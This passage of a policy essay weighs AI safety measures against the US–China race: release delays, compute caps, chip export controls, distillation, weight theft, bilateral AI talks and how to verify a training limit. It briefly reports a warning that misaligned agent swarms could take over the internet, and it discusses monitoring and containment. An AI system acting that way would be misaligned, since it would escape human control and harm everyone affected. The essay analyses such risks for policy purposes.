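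Delaying the release of American models might slow China somewhat as a side effect. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects a delay to do little harm to America's true lead and perhaps to widen it. But delaying releases doesn't slow progress inside the American companies, so it addresses public misuse better than the risks of training.

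Cutting the compute that companies may use would slow training directly. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute (four doublings) is worth 13 months, or about 3.25 months per doubling. American companies that gave up half their compute would lose 3.25 months of their lead, and those that gave up three-quarters would lose 6.5 months. This rough rule suggests that companies could accept fairly strict limits on compute before China caught up, though the larger cut would use up most of a seven-month lead.

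### Chips, distillation and stolen models

A government can protect the lead by making it harder for others to catch up. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling, and close off remote access to data centres abroad. He backs three bills on these subjects, according to thezvi, who also tends to support them. In November, Diario TI reported that new American rules on remote access had led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia.

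Distillation is harder to stop. In September, Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models to collect material on software engineering and long tasks, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect such campaigns. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Customers also need to see what a coding model does on their computers, and a rival can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning.

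A country could erase the lead at once by stealing the weights of an American model. It would not need to do the training run itself, and it could remove any safeguards the developer had built in. Anthropic is using part of its delay to set up computing systems that protect weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This weakens the objection that safety always makes a developer lose its lead, because a company gains nothing by training its next model a few weeks sooner if a rival then steals it.

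### Whether an unsafe lead is worth having

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition in AI between the United States and China will produce no winners and many losers. If nobody can reliably control a much more capable model, building one first will not give a country control of it.

This is a good answer to someone who wants to train such a model first in order to be safe, but it is less reassuring about a rival who carries on training. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. An American company that had paused would suffer from such an attack as much as anyone else. The answer also applies mainly to models that nobody can control. A model that reliably obeys a hostile government gives that government an advantage, even if it behaves badly towards everyone else.

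Partial participation can still reduce the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If four of them adopt criteria that reduce their risk to 0.5% each, and the fifth refuses, the total falls to:

1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.98) = 3.9%

The fifth developer may become more dangerous if the others' caution gives it the lead. But its risk would have to rise almost fourfold, from 2% to about 7.8%, before the criteria did more harm than good. Someone who thinks one developer is far more reckless than the rest could reasonably expect such a rise. The objection is weaker if the non-participating developer is well behind, because it first has to catch up.

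### Attempts at a wider agreement

Employees of AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Amodei links to it in his September essay and uses the same phrase for his own plan. Staff can influence an employer that competes hard to recruit them, but the letter doesn't bind any company, and American employees have little influence over a Chinese one.

In May 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments made after the two leaders met in Washington in September. They describe a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", while Beijing's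 text uses only "AI".

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said after the meeting that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the other accounts of the meeting don't mention one.

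None of these announcements limits training. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the two governments also remained divided over AI chips and export controls.

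Even the incident channel is unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. This would take less work than a limit on training, and it would be a useful test of whether the two governments can manage anything harder.

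Amodei proposes starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory tests before release. A shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow. He thinks widening the American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. This timetable is hard to reconcile with his warning about what agents might do within a year.

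### How to check a training limit abroad

Outsiders can't easily verify a pause even in the United States. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run, or will see the day the run begins. Evaluators inside the company could check both dates. China probably wouldn't give American inspectors the same access, and the United States would presumably refuse to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic.

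A limit on compute is the easiest kind to check from a distance, because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose one advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days then needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the run would use about 40 megawatts, enough for a small city. Satellites, electricity records and chip sales could help reveal a site of that size. But a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit MIRI researchers proposed, needs only about 290 chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Stricter limits are therefore harder to verify, but a limit of 10²⁶ would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

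Inspectors who find the chips still need to check what they are used for. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights. The developer would keep records of its training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check that the records explained the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. This scheme would be much harder to organise for RL, where a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when it serves customers. A limit on perplexity or capability would be harder still to check, because inspectors would have to test the model itself.

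Arms control shows why verification matters. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Inspections of nuclear sites work better, partly because inspectors can measure nuclear material. Inspectors could also count chips, but better software can get far more out of the same chips, so any limit on compute would need regular revision.

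Countries that join an agreement can sometimes put pressure on those that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. An AI agreement could similarly reserve advanced chips for countries that accept inspections. Withholding chips would be a larger version of the penalty in the payoff example. It would become less effective as China learned to make better chips.

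### Which criteria could work without everyone

Containment and monitoring are worth having even if every rival refuses them, because they reduce the chance of a company's own accidents. They also slow development relatively little. By a rule of thumb based on IFP's estimate, the extra 20% of computing power for OpenAI's monitoring is equivalent to less than one month of progress. Strong protection for model weights is also worthwhile without rivals' participation, because it preserves a lead over them and reduces misuse.

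Tests before release could work in one country if they applied to every model sold there, including foreign ones, but they would not stop someone from downloading an untested model released elsewhere. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, a test that blocks a dangerous ability in American models gives society a few useful months to prepare.

A rule requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successor can stay in place longer if it legally binds every leading American company. But the United States would stay ahead of China only while the total delay is smaller than its lead. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, which suggests that a wait of this length might just fit within the current lead.

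A fixed ceiling on capability is the safety criterion least likely to survive if some developers or countries do not take part. If American companies stopped at today's frontier, Chinese developers might reach the same level in about seven months, or in a year or more if they struggled without new American models to follow. After that, the ceiling would limit only the countries that accepted it. A law could let a regulator raise the ceiling when a developer outside the agreement approached it, but this would bring back the exception for competitors that weakens the companies' own policies. The regulator's version would still have one advantage, because a public authority would decide whether the rival was really that close, rather than a company with a model to sell.
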